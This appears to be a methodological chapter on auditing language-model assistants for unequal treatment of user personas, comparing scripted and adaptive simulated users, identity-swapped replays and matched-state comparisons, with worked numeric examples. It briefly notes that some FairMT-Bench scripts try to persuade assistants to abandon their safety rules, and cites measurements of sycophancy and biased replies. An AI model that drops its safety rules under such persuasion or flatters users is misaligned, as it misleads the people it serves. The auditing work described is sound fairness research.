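A script extends the control from the opening to every user message. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, made scripts from Reddit posts asking for support. A language model cut each post into fragments, usually four to eight, averaging 23 words each. It kept the poster's own words but removed greetings and remarks to the forum. Star and colleagues then sent the fragments to the assistant one at a time, in order, regardless of its replies.

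They fixed the messages for two reasons. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users often behave unlike real ones, and a script gives every assistant the same unfolding story. The design works well for comparing assistants. Because Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3-7B received the same fragments, the users' words can't explain why OLMo expressed sympathy in 39.9% of its replies and Llama in 3.1%.

Comparing groups is harder. The posts came from five communities, for women, men, mothers, fathers and nonbinary people. Llama's part of the audit had 472 conversations with 3,170 turns, and another model labelled each reply with up to three kinds of support. Llama gave advice in 66.4% of its replies to posts from the fathers' forum and 49.8% for the women's forum. It gave encouragement in 44.9% of its replies to posts from the men's forum and 28.5% for the women's forum, the lowest rate of the five.

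The users asked about different things, so these figures may not show that Llama gives women less help because of their gender. Fathers often wrote about practical problems such as daycare and custody, which invite advice. Posts in the men's forum were more reflective. Star and colleagues adjusted for the turn number and for how distressed the user seemed, which they estimated from the model's internal activity. The odds of encouragement were still 2.18 times as high for the men's forum as for the women's. But this adjustment doesn't account for differences in topic and style, and they warn against reading the results as the effect of identity.

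Fixing the messages within each post does not make one community's posts comparable to another's. To test whether Llama treats mothers and fathers differently, an auditor would have to send the same post about daycare twice, changing only whether it appears to come from a mother or a father.

### The same words in different voices

With speech, an auditor can signal a different persona without changing the words. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write short requests, such as a job applicant's background followed by a question about suitability for the post, and told it not to mention gender, age or accent. Speech synthesisers then read the requests aloud in young and elderly, male and female voices, and in five accents. The researchers also turned off randomness in the replies, so the first replies to the same request could differ only because of the sound of the voice.

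For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate of favourable decisions on the same request differed by 0.198 on average between young and elderly voices, and by 0.047 between accents. The voices for age and gender came from one synthesiser and the accents from another, so the software may explain part of the gap between the two figures. Voices within a group, such as those of two young men, also differ, but Wu and colleagues do not report the equivalent of a same-persona control, which would compare voices from the same group.

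The later turns are less certain to have kept the same wording. In the experiment on reversed decisions, each follow-up rejected the assistant's previous answer and stressed the alternative. Wu and colleagues do not say whether these follow-ups were identical in every voice. If they responded to details of each reply, the words may have changed along with the voice. An auditor should check the published data and code before relying on the gaps between voices in that experiment.

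Scripting identical follow-ups would still not make the conversation histories identical, because the script controls only the user's messages and the assistant's replies can vary. The assistant might tell one user "no, because you lack management experience" and another "no, although your background is strong". Even if both users then send the same message, the second is in a better position to argue.

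### Scripted or adaptive users?

A scripted user can't respond to anything the assistant writes. In one conversation from Star and colleagues' audit, a 16-year-old writes that his girlfriend is pregnant, and Llama asks how the couple will manage school, work and parenting. His next message says that he wants to be a good husband and father. It doesn't answer the question because he had already written it for a forum. Star and colleagues acknowledge that real users, unlike scripted ones, return to earlier points, go off on tangents and adjust what they disclose.

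In a persona audit, scripted user messages can hide the unequal treatment that the auditor is looking for. Suppose the tenants mention their photographs only if the assistant asks about them. The assistant asks persona A in 90% of conversations and persona B in 70%, and its advice scores 9 points with the photographs and 5 without. With adaptive users, A averages 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6 and B averages 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.8, a gap of 0.8 points. With a script, both personas average 9 if it includes the photographs and 5 if it doesn't, so the final advice shows no gap even though the assistant fails to ask B three times as often as A. The auditor could still detect the problem by scoring whether the assistant asks.

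Hida and colleagues argue for adaptive users. In their test, DyMT-ESB, GPT-4o mini wrote each user message in response to the conversation so far and steered the conversation towards a particular stereotype. For comparison, they used the same stereotypes in FairMT-Bench, an existing test with prewritten user messages. GPT-4o mini also rated how coherent each conversation was, from 1 to 5. Averages for the six assistants ranged from 4.59 to 4.97 with adaptive users and from 3.03 to 3.50 with scripts. These ratings may be biased towards GPT-4o mini's own writing, but three of the researchers separately checked 125 of the adaptive messages and found that 99% fitted the conversation. The scripts also led to far more refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once in 62.8% of scripted conversations and in 1.0% of adaptive ones.

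The results for bias also differed. Llama gave at least one biased reply in 48.9% of scripted conversations and 18.8% of adaptive ones, while Gemma3-12B did so in 40.7% and 20.0%. Llama's rate was therefore higher than Gemma's in scripted conversations and lower in adaptive ones, although the adaptive difference of 1.2 points between sets of 480 conversations could easily be due to chance. The large drop for both models cannot be attributed to the adaptive user, because some FairMT-Bench scripts plant false claims about a group or try to persuade the assistant to abandon its safety rules, which DyMT-ESB does not do. Hida and colleagues state that the comparison is not a controlled test of scripts against adaptive users.

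Hida and colleagues mainly argue that short scripts miss how bias develops over time. In some of their conversations, bias first appeared after turn five, and in 4.6% to 10% it returned after an unbiased reply. Both patterns can arise by chance. If each of ten replies independently had a 4% chance of bias, the first biased reply would come after turn five in 15% of conversations, and bias would return after an unbiased reply in about 5%. A longer script could also reveal both patterns, though an adaptive user has the advantage that its messages continue to make sense however long the conversation lasts. Hida and colleagues did not rerun their conversations, so how much the patterns would vary between runs is unknown. They also varied stereotypes rather than personas, so their results do not show whether scripts make gaps between users look larger or smaller.

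In persona audits, whether to use a script depends mainly on whether the outcome being measured requires the user to respond to what the assistant says. A script is adequate for testing whether an assistant abandons its position under a fixed series of objections, but not for testing medical consultations or legal advice, where much of the assistant's work is asking for facts. Before using a script, the auditor can run it a few times and count how often the next scripted message ignores a direct question from the assistant. If this happens more often with one persona, the script itself may be creating a difference, because that user appears to evade more questions.

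As a compromise, the auditor can write one answer for each fact, such as "Yes, I took photographs on the day I moved out", and let the simulator choose which answer to send but not change the words. Both personas then disclose a fact in the same words, but only if the assistant asks for it. This takes more preparation than using a simulator that writes its own messages, and it fails when the assistant asks something unexpected. The auditor can also take the script from a recorded conversation, so that the messages fit the assistant's replies in at least one run.

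### Which effect does each design estimate?

In the earlier notation, a script is a simulator policy p(h) that depends only on the turn number. It can't react to the identity cue, even if the assistant mentions it, so running the same script with two cues estimates a total effect of the cue. But this is the effect for a user who never reacts to anything, and the effect can vary with the user's behaviour.

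| Design | What is the same for both personas | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared opening, then two persona cards | First message and first reply | Total effect of the persona from the second user message on |
| Shared opening, then one policy and two cues | First message, first reply and policy | Total effect of the cue from the point where it appears |
| One script with two cues | All user messages | Fixed-history effect in the first reply, then total effect of the cue for a user who doesn't react |
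| A different script for each group | Only the procedure | None of the three, because the groups bring different problems |
| Adaptive users with two persona cards | Task and facts | Total effect of the persona |
| Adaptive users with one policy and two cues | Task, facts and policy | Total effect of the cue |

PersonaChatBench uses a shared opening and two persona cards, so its total effect leaves out anything that happened in the opening. The spoken-dialogue study comes closest to using one script with two cues, if the follow-ups had the same wording. The comparison between Reddit communities used a different script for each group. DyMT-ESB has an adaptive user but no personas, so it estimates none of these effects unless an auditor adds personas.

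An auditor can also run a script and an adaptive user on the same task with the same two cues. In the example with the photographs, the gap in the final advice is zero with the script and 0.8 points with the adaptive user. Since the cue is the only difference between the personas in both cases, the 0.8 points must come from how the adaptive user responds to the assistant's replies. The auditor then knows to search the transcripts for questions that the assistant asked only one persona.

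## Replaying one conversation with the identity cue swapped

An auditor can replay a recorded conversation instead of writing a script in advance. To do this, the auditor feeds the conversation to the assistant again with the identity cue changed, for example by presenting the teacher's conversation as the warehouse worker's. If the swap changes nothing else, any systematic difference in the new replies comes from the cue.

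Researchers have used recordings in a similar way to audit recommendation systems. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from a real person's viewing history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history, while the other three followed YouTube's suggestions by a fixed rule, such as always playing the top one. On average, these three watched less partisan content than the account that followed the person's history, and the gap was widest for people who had watched a lot of far-right videos. The researchers ran the experiment an average of 2.6 times for each of 125 people, because accounts with identical histories still get different suggestions.

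Those accounts changed their behaviour after a shared history, whereas a persona audit changes the user's identity. Viewing histories are also easier to replay than conversations, because a recorded video can be played regardless of what the site has just suggested, while a chat message usually responds to the chatbot's last reply.

### The procedure

1. Record a conversation between the assistant and one persona. Keep everything the assistant received, including the operator's instructions, stored information about the user and the results of any tools, and note the model version and temperature.
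2. Find every identity cue. The teacher's introduction is the obvious one, but a later message may mention former pupils, and the assistant may have written "as a retired teacher, you'll know how to word this".
3. Write the swapped version. Replace each cue with one for the other persona and leave the rest alone. If the swap adds a sentence to one version, add a neutral sentence of similar length to the other.
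4. Check that the meaning is unchanged. Both versions need the same facts, dates and request, and a reader who doesn't know which is the original should find both plausible.
5. Generate new replies, many times under each cue. The original version needs new replies too, because the recorded reply is only one draw and may come from an older version of the model.
6. Score the replies blind. Remove any mention of the persona from them and mix the two sets, so that the judge can't tell which cue produced which reply.

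The fourth step fails more often than one might expect. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested language models that grade customer-service employees from call transcripts. They edited transcripts to change the employee's apparent gender, ethnicity, religion or disability, among other things. For ethnicity and religion, one version changed only the name, and another also added words such as "Inshallah" or a little Spanish.

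A language model then checked whether each edited transcript kept its original meaning. It rejected 20% of the ethnicity and religion variants, 5% of those that changed the employee's manner of speaking, and at most 0.5% in the other categories. The researchers retried rejected edits up to three times and discarded those that kept failing. Human reviewers judged 98% of the modified transcripts with linguistic cues to be equivalent to the originals.

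A check like this also determines which conversations stay in the audit. If the teacher's landlord is a former pupil who keeps bringing up old grudges, no simple swap will preserve the story, and the auditor must drop the conversation. The audit then covers mostly conversations that mention identity once or twice, and the assistant may react to identity least in those.

### Three forms of replay

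A next-reply replay keeps the conversation history fixed, swaps the identity cue and regenerates only the next reply. This estimates the fixed-history effect for that history. Because the new reply comes last, there are no later recorded messages that could be inconsistent with it.

A user-message replay keeps the user's messages fixed and regenerates every reply, so the assistant's first reaction to the cue can influence its later replies. Like any scripted conversation, it estimates the total effect of the cue for a user who sends the same messages whatever the assistant writes.

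A branched replay keeps the history up to turn t fixed, swaps the cue and has the simulator write the rest of the user's messages. If the simulator follows the same policy under both cues, the replay estimates the total effect of the cue from turn t on, among conversations with that history. If the simulator also switches persona, the replay estimates the total effect of the persona from that turn on.

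The three forms can give different results for the same assistant. In the earlier example, the assistant asks one persona about the photographs in 90% of conversations and the other in 70%. If users answer only what they are asked, this lowers the score of the second persona's final advice by 0.8 points. Suppose this is the assistant's only fault, and that in the recording it asked about the photographs and the teacher said yes.

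| Replay | Result |
|---|---|
| Next reply, after the opening message | A gap of 20 percentage points in how often the assistant asks |
| Next reply, after the user has mentioned the photographs | No gap |
| User messages only | A gap of 20 percentage points in the first reply, none in the final advice |
| Branch after the opening message | A gap of 0.8 points in the final advice |
| Branch after the first reply | No gap |

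Every row is correct, but an auditor could use three of them to report that the final advice or the next reply shows no bias. The choice of turn matters as much as the form of replay, so the auditor should choose the turns, including the first reply, before looking at any results.

### Saving and branching a conversation

Branching a conversation requires more than a copy of the transcript. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes DIVERT, a system that tests customer-service assistants by resuming saved conversations. Before each user turn, DIVERT saves the history, the state of the assistant and its tools, the simulator's context and the random seed. The state of the tools matters because the assistant may have changed something with them. If it cancelled a booking, for example, a branch from before the cancellation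 has to restore that booking, or the database won't match the conversation.

DIVERT changes the user's message but not the user's identity. A language model picks a turn where a different message is likely to change the assistant's behaviour. The system then generates three alternative messages and continues with the one least similar to the original. On a set of airline tasks, running two full conversations and four branches per task revealed failures in 43 tasks, while running six full conversations per task revealed failures in 40 and used slightly more tokens.

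A persona audit could save and restore conversations in the same way, with four changes.

- DIVERT looks for turns where a change should matter most. This is useful for finding failures but would exaggerate the average effect of a cue, so an audit should fix the turns in advance or draw them at random.
- Restoring the original seed gives only one draw per branch, so an audit needs several seeds.
- The cue has to change in the whole history. Otherwise, the user is a teacher in the first message and a warehouse worker in the fifth.
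- The simulator's saved context may include the first persona's card and a private plan. A simulator that still has the teacher's card may write "when I was teaching" after the swap, so the card should leave out identity from the start.

Once the simulator is free, the result also depends on how realistically it behaves. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulators tend to cooperate until the task is done, while real users often give up. The researchers showed models 735 real conversations that users had abandoned after eight turns, and asked after each turn whether the user would leave. GPT 5.4 identified the right turn in 3.9% of conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%. If worse replies would drive real warehouse workers away, a simulator that stays will make the gap after the branch look too small.

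### How strongly earlier replies affect later ones

A frozen history may largely determine the next reply and leave the cue little effect. The closest evidence comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took 627 tasks, such as writing code or summarising documents, and had a simulated user reveal each task piece by piece to five models. They then replayed the recorded user messages after editing the model's earlier replies.

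History neutralization replaces every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and regenerates the last one. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). The shorter history doesn't explain the effect, because in a subset of 264 conversations, the single word raised scores by 0.069 and repeating it to match the length of the original replies raised them by 0.068.

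The average change is small because large changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Neutralization lowered the average score of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, by 0.149. On tasks with a pass or fail result, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Overall, 26% of results changed, and the success rate rose by 5.6 percentage points. An identity swap could also change many conversations while barely moving the average, although some of these changes would probably have occurred in a rerun without any edit.

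In their second experiment, called Turn Surgery, Li and colleagues neutralized one of the model's replies at a time. They kept the earlier history unchanged, replayed the recorded user messages that followed, and had the model rewrite all its later replies. They selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these, at least one edit improved the final score.

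It is easy to read too much into that figure. Each conversation had about six edits, and each edit gave the model another chance at a task it had failed or done badly. If a rerun with no edit improved the score 15% of the time, six reruns would produce at least one improvement in 62% of conversations. The average share of edits that improved the score, 31.5%, is more informative. 10.8% of edits lowered the score. But the study compares edited replays with the original run, so it doesn't show how many of these improvements a rerun without edits would have produced.

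Li and colleagues chose the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more at temperature 0. Only 43 of the 60 edits (71.7%) gave the same type of result in all three runs, whether better, unchanged or worse. An auditor who replays each version once will therefore mistake some chance differences for effects of the cue, even at temperature 0.

These experiments changed the assistant's earlier replies but not the user's identity. They also don't capture how a real user might have responded to a different reply. For a persona audit, they support only the conclusion that the assistant's earlier replies can change the outcome even when every user message stays the same.

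### Evidence from identity edits

An auditor can also remove the identity cue instead of swapping it. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison in training language models, whose responses it scores on many separate behaviours, including discrimination. An assistant's low rating of a female job candidate doesn't prove discrimination, because she may be less qualified. The grading model can therefore request a new response to the same prompt without the demographic details and check whether the assistant's judgement changes.

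An auditor could also replay a recorded conversation with the identity cue removed. Comparing that reply with the replies to each persona can show whether the assistant favours one persona or penalises the other, which a swap alone can't. Suppose the next reply scores 8 with the teacher's cue, and 7 with either the warehouse worker's cue or no cue. The assistant is then giving the teacher better advice than it gives an anonymous user, while the warehouse worker's advice is as good as an anonymous user's. Removing the cue also means the auditor doesn't have to invent a second identity that fits the conversation.

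However, a stripped history differs from the original not only in identity but also in how much personal information it contains, and an assistant may respond to the mere presence of a personal detail. The version with no identity is therefore best used as a third condition alongside the two personas. In Gaebler, Isley and colleagues' method, the grading is also not blind, because the grader requests the second response itself. Their score records only that the treatment differs, which can be enough for a penalty in training, but an audit also needs to establish who benefits.

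Mayilvaghanan and colleagues changed identities inside recorded conversations. They had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions about 3,000 real transcripts, such as whether the employee had acknowledged the customer's concern, and counted how often an edit reversed the answer. Each model's average reversal rate was between 5.4% and 13.0%. These averages also cover edits unrelated to identity, such as notes about the employee's past performance, which caused some of the largest changes. The researchers also had each model grade the same unedited transcripts several times to measure how often its answers varied by chance, so readers can check whether the edits caused more reversals than that. The reversal rate counts changes in either direction equally, so it doesn't show which group gets worse grades.

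Their design resembles a next-reply replay, but the model takes no part in the conversation. The only new text is the model's evaluation of an employee, and the swapped identity is that employee's. None of these studies replays a whole conversation with the user's identity swapped, so the case for doing so in a persona audit rests on these related experiments and on the logic of such a replay.

### An answer to a question nobody asked

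Suppose the auditor replays the teacher's messages with the warehouse worker's cue, and the assistant now asks whether the lease is still in force. In the original conversation, the assistant had asked the teacher about photographs, so the next recorded message says that there are photographs and gives the move-out date, but doesn't mention the lease.

As with a script written in advance, such a mismatch can hide the harm of a poor question or make the user look evasive, so the auditor should count how often it happens. In an earlier example, the assistant first asked about the photographs in 70% of conversations with the teacher and 50% with the warehouse worker. A recorded answer about the photographs would therefore not fit the question in 30% of replays with the teacher's cue and 50% with the warehouse worker's. Dropping those replays would make the comparison worse, because it would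 remove the runs in which the assistant treated the warehouse worker differently. It's better to report the mismatch rates as a finding. If the auditor wants to compare the final advice, they can use a branched replay from the opening message, so that the user answers the question the assistant asks.

### Treatment already in the history

A next-reply replay avoids that problem, but it keeps the earlier conversation fixed, as does any measure of the fixed-history effect. Once the assistant has offered to write the teacher a letter, it will probably write it even if the auditor swaps the cue. Replaying both tenants' conversations from the third turn may therefore show no effect, even though the originals ended four points apart.

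The auditor can check whether earlier replies are hiding the cue's effect by replaying the conversation from several turns. If swapping the cue has a large effect after the opening message but none by the third turn, the later result mainly reflects the influence of the earlier replies. A user-message replay also helps, because the assistant generates those earlier replies again under the new cue.

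Another option is to use history neutralization, replacing the earlier replies with the same placeholder under both cues. If the cue's effect then grows, the recorded replies were probably masking it. But the neutralized history is artificial, and the assistant may answer differently only because its own advice is missing.

The assistant's earlier replies can also mention the first persona. Changing "as a retired teacher, you'll know how to word this" to "as a warehouse worker, you'll know how to word this" creates a sentence that the assistant might never write. Deleting the remark from both versions is safer, but it also removes a small part of the treatment under study.

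### Cues that survive the swap

The teacher writes in full paragraphs and mentions marking essays. If the auditor changes only the introduction, the user claims to be a warehouse worker but still sounds like a teacher. A small effect may then mean that the assistant treats both personas alike, or that it relies on the writing style and ignores the stated job.

To check whether other identity cues remain, the auditor can delete the introductions, show a language model the rest of each user's messages, and ask which persona wrote them. If the model guesses correctly much more often than chance, the messages still contain cues. Guesses no better than chance don't prove that the cues are gone, because the assistant may react to features of the text without being able to name the group.

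Rewriting the teacher's messages in the warehouse worker's style removes the conflict, but it can also remove facts or make the request less clear. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' two versions for ethnicity and religion suggest a compromise in which the auditor runs the swap twice, once with the label alone and once with the label and the matching style. The first run estimates the effect of the stated identity when the user writes like a teacher, and the second estimates the combined effect of label and style. If only the second shows a gap, the auditor can't yet tell whether the assistant is reacting to the group or to the wording.

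### Identities that don't fit the story

If the teacher mentioned living in the flat for eleven years, the swap produces a warehouse worker who immigrated two years ago but has rented the flat for eleven. The assistant may reasonably ask about the dates, which uses a turn that the teacher's conversation spent on the photographs. The audit would then record worse service for the warehouse worker because of a contradiction that the auditor introduced.

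A check for unchanged meaning can miss this, because the rental period is the same in both versions. The auditor also needs to have plausibility judged separately by readers who see only one version and don't know whether it's the original. If a transcript is implausible under either cue, the auditor has to discard both versions. It's easier to prevent the problem by giving both personas the same facts before recording, chosen to fit either identity, such as a tenancy that began less than two years ago.

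Some implausible combinations are merely rare. A few warehouse workers do write like lawyers, and an assistant that doubts what such a user says may be relying on a stereotype. So the auditor should drop self-contradictory transcripts and keep those that are only unusual.

### Crossing both cues with both histories

If an auditor records only the teacher's conversations, every warehouse worker conversation in the audit is an edited version of one of them, so any problem with the editing looks like an effect of identity. The auditor can avoid this by recording conversations with both personas and replaying each one under both cues. The scores in this invented example are averages for the next reply.

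| | Teacher's histories | Warehouse worker's histories |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's cue | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Warehouse worker's cue | 8.4 | 5.0 |

The cue makes a difference of 0.2 points in the teacher's histories and 1.2 points in the warehouse worker's. The first figure is what teachers would lose if the assistant took them for warehouse workers at that point, and the second is what warehouse workers would gain if it took them for teachers. An audit that recorded only teachers' conversations would have reported 0.2 points and missed most of the problem.

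When the two sources disagree, either the effect of the cue really depends on the history or the editing has distorted the replies. A little algebra helps to tell these apart. Write d for the true effect of the cue, and assume for now that it's the same in all histories. Write k for the number of points that a reply loses because the transcript has been through an edit. In the teacher's histories, the warehouse worker's version is the edited one, and in the warehouse worker's histories it's the teacher's version. The gaps in favour of the teacher's cue are therefore

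gap in the teacher's histories = d + k

gap in the warehouse worker's histories = d − k

The average of the two gaps is d, and half the difference between them is k. If the gaps were 1.2 and 0.2 points, the effect of the cue would be 0.7 points and the loss from editing would be 0.5. An auditor with only the teacher's histories would overestimate the cue's effect by 0.5 points.

In the table, the gaps are the other way round, so k would be −0.5. That would mean the assistant gives better replies to edited transcripts than to originals, which is unlikely. More plausibly, the cue matters more in the warehouse worker's histories. The teacher's histories already contain the photographs and the missed deadline, so good advice is easy to give, while the warehouse worker's histories leave more to the assistant's judgement.

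The signs alone can't show whether editing caused the gaps, since a real difference between histories can also produce gaps of 1.2 and 0.2. The auditor can measure the effect of editing directly with a sham edit, which goes through the same process but keeps the persona. For example, "I'm a retired schoolteacher" becomes "I used to teach at a school and have since retired". If sham edits leave the scores unchanged, clumsy rewriting probably didn't cause the gaps, though a swap can still create contradictions that a sham edit doesn't.

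Sometimes the cue helps the teacher in one set of histories and the warehouse worker in the other. The average gap may then be close to zero even though the assistant reacts to identity in both sets, so the auditor should report the two gaps separately. Agreement between the sets is reassuring, but only about the assistant's next reply.

The table's two columns also differ, by 2.4 points with the teacher's cue and 3.4 with the warehouse worker's. These differences combine what the users had written with how the assistant had already treated them. To separate the two, the auditor can replay both sets of user messages under both cues and regenerate every reply. If the difference between the columns shrinks, the recorded replies accounted for part of it. The rest comes from the users' messages, but even those reflect how the assistant treated each persona in the original conversations. The teacher,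 for example, mentioned the photographs only after the assistant had asked.

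## Comparing conversations at matched points

A replay puts both personas in the same position, but it requires access to the assistant. An auditor who has only logs, such as those from real users or a model the provider has withdrawn, can look for matched states instead. The conversations run freely, and the auditor looks for points where a conversation with the teacher and one with the warehouse worker agree on the features judged relevant, then compares the assistant's next replies. Whether the cue is the only explanation for a difference between those replies depends on how completely the features describe the situation and on how each conversation got there.

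### Defining a state

A state is a summary of the history. Fresh and Shin write it as s = φ(h), where φ is the rule that turns a history h into a summary. For the tenants, φ could record five features.

| Feature | Example | Why it affects the next reply |
|---|---|---|
| Facts disclosed | Photographs and move-out date, but not how the rent was paid | Advice can use only what the assistant knows |
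| Question pending | How to demand the money | It sets the subject of the reply |
| Assistant's commitments | An offer to draft a letter | The assistant will probably do what it offered |
| User's mood | Annoyed by a vague answer | It may change the tone and length of the reply |
| Turn number | Fourth user message | Models can lose track in long conversations |

In principle, such a summary could contain everything in the history that affects what comes next. Fresh and Shin doubt that researchers could specify or observe one for a real conversation, so they define their effects using the full history.

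Exact matching pairs only conversations that agree on every feature, so it soon runs out of pairs. Suppose the auditor tracks six facts and four commitments, each present or absent, along with five possible questions, three moods and five turns. That makes 2⁶ × 2⁴ × 5 × 3 × 5 = 76,800 possible states, so among a few hundred conversations, two will rarely share a state after the opening.

Coarsened matching merges similar values. For example, the auditor might record only whether the assistant knows about both, one or neither of the photographs and the move-out date. This produces more pairs, but a teacher who gave the date can now be matched with a warehouse worker who mentioned the photographs, and those two users need different advice. Fresh and Shin describe the same trade-off for histories grouped by low, medium or high civility. Coarse groups contain more cases to compare, but those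 cases vary more, so the comparison needs stronger assumptions. Coarsening also changes the question from one about a particular history to one about a type of conversation, and an average over types depends on how common each type is in the data.

A third option is to match on text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor can pair each of the teacher's histories with the warehouse worker's history that has the closest embedding. But two conversations about withheld deposits may be close even though only one user has photographs. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 user simulators with real users. Every simulator looked close to the real users when the raw conversations were embedded,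 which the paper attributes to overlap in wording and subject matter. Embeddings also pick up writing style, so the nearest match for a warehouse worker may be an unusually terse teacher.

### States that only one persona reaches

All three methods need overlap, meaning that conversations with both personas reach the same state. Suppose 40% of the warehouse worker's conversations turn to month-to-month tenancy and none of the teacher's do. The auditor has to drop those conversations because they have no match. The comparison then covers only the states to which the assistant led both users, which are likely to be where it had treated them most alike. The auditor should therefore report what share of each persona's conversations had a match.

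Looser matching can hide a lack of overlap without fixing it. If the auditor merges "asked about the lease" and "asked about the photographs" into "asked about the tenancy", nearly every conversation has a match, but the comparison leaves out the difference that sent the two tenants in different directions.

### The same question after different histories

Several experiments show how much is left out when a conversation's state is defined by only a few features. They all compared a model's answers to the same question after different histories, though none varied the user's persona.

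In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) built conversations from existing test questions, placing similar questions next to each other. They looked for three behaviours: false answers, refusals and sycophancy. Some questions came up in more than one conversation, and for 9% to 33% of these, depending on the test set, Llama 3.1 8B showed the behaviour in one conversation but not in another. The model always chose the most probable token, so the different histories are the likely cause. In a further test, they held the question fixed and varied whether the model's previous reply had shown the behaviour. Their figures imply that the behaviour was 3 to 20 percentage points more likely if it had. In their wider results, replies two and three turns back also had an influence, but a much smaller one. A state that records only the pending question, or only the last exchange,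 is therefore incomplete.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) describes a tighter comparison, in which three small models received the same final request, with matched seeds, after different histories. The most sensitive model was correct in 41 of 46 cases with no history and in 42 after a neutral exchange. It was correct in 32 when the history contained its own earlier correct answer, and in 16 after a full conversation in which the user pressured it. The other two models changed much less.

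Matching on the facts disclosed doesn't solve the problem either. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, split 48 school mathematics problems into pieces and had the user reveal one piece per turn. At the final turn, a model saw either the whole conversation or only the user's messages, so it had the same facts and question either way. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of the problems when it saw its own earlier replies and 90% when it didn't. Mistral-7B solved 6% and 35%. Llama-4 Scout solved 85% and 96%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

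Şenol also ran 100-turn conversations in which the model had to keep track of something like a budget or a stock of goods. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. When a short, correct summary replaced the history, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. A model can therefore give very different answers in two conversations that contain the same facts, because one is longer. The models tested were small or older, so current models may lose less accuracy.

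A fuller summary helps only partly. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, took 180 real conversations and had GPT-5.4 mini answer the last user message three times: with the full conversation, with no history, and with a summary of up to 160 words. The summary listed things like goals, constraints, rejected options and open questions, which is more than most auditors would code. A second model judged whether two answers differed in a way that could change what the user does. The answer without history differed from the full-conversation answer in 44.7% of cases, and the answer with the summary differed from it in 30.8%.

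Some of the 30.8% is due to chance, because Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition. Average quality differed by only 0.01 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Matching on a good summary may therefore be adequate for comparing average scores but not for comparing which recommendation each persona received. Tannenbaum also left out sensitive medical, legal and financial requests, which are often the subject of persona audits.

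What φ leaves out biases a comparison only if it differs systematically between the personas. Otherwise, it adds noise. A systematic difference is likely in a persona audit because the assistant may already have reacted to the cue in its earlier replies. If the assistant has offered the teacher a letter and the state doesn't record the offer, the assistant's next reply to the teacher will look better in a supposedly matched state. The persona did cause that difference, but several turns earlier than the auditor thinks.

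### Coding the features

Auditors can use features from existing work. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) codes what each user message adds to a request. In its constructed example, a user first asks for a light laptop for travel, which adds a purpose and an attribute. The second message adds a budget and a requirement for Linux support, and the third rejects a suggestion. These codes form a running record of the request, so the auditor can look up its state at any turn.

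Mehri and colleagues code behaviour more broadly. A language model describes each user under six headings. Four cover how the user makes requests, responds to the assistant, provides background and writes, and the other two apply standard schemes for labelling what each message does, such as informing or affirming. The background heading includes whether the user volunteered information or gave it only when the assistant asked, a distinction that is crucial for matching. Mehri and colleagues then embed these descriptions instead of the transcripts. As a check, 15 people saw sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. This shows that the clusters make sense to readers, but not that the descriptions are accurate, because the readers didn't see the conversations.

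An auditor would have to change this scheme in two ways to use it for matching. Mehri and colleagues describe whole conversations, but a state may include only what happened before the reply under comparison, or the auditor would be matching on the consequences of that reply. The headings also cover only the user, so the auditor needs to add the assistant's commitments. The auditor should also hide the identity cue from the coding model, which may otherwise describe the same short message as "efficient" from one persona and "reluctant" from the other.

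### How matching can reverse the sign

The main objection to matching, even with perfect coding, is that the persona influences which conversations reach a given state. Suppose good advice depends on the tenant's income, because people on low incomes can get free legal help. Half the users volunteer their income, and the other half give it only if asked. The assistant always asks persona A and never asks persona B.

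| | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who volunteer their income | 9 | 9 |
| Users who give it only if asked | 7 (asked) | 4 (not asked) |
| Average of all conversations | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Average where the income was disclosed | 8.0 | 9.0 |

Overall, A does better by 1.5 points. An auditor might reasonably compare only conversations in which the user disclosed their income, so that the assistant has the same information in each. In that comparison, B does better by one point. B's reserved users are excluded because the assistant didn't ask for their income, while A's reserved users remain and lower A's average. The more often the assistant fails to ask B's reserved users, the more of them this comparison leaves out.

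Methodologists call this post-treatment bias, because the comparison depends on an event that the treatment, here the persona, has affected. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give the example of a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. If researchers compare only students with little interest in politics after the class, those who took it are students who stayed uninterested despite it. They may vote less than uninterested students who never took the class, even though it discouraged nobody. Montgomery and colleagues show that the bias can be of any size and in either direction, and that a larger sample does not remove it. They found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals conditioned on a post-treatment variable, and that 9 of these showed that the treatment had affected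 that variable.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a comparison at a fixed value of a later event M is generally not causal unless M(1) = M(0), meaning the treatment leaves M unchanged. The treatment doesn't change disclosure for users who volunteer their income, but it does for the others.

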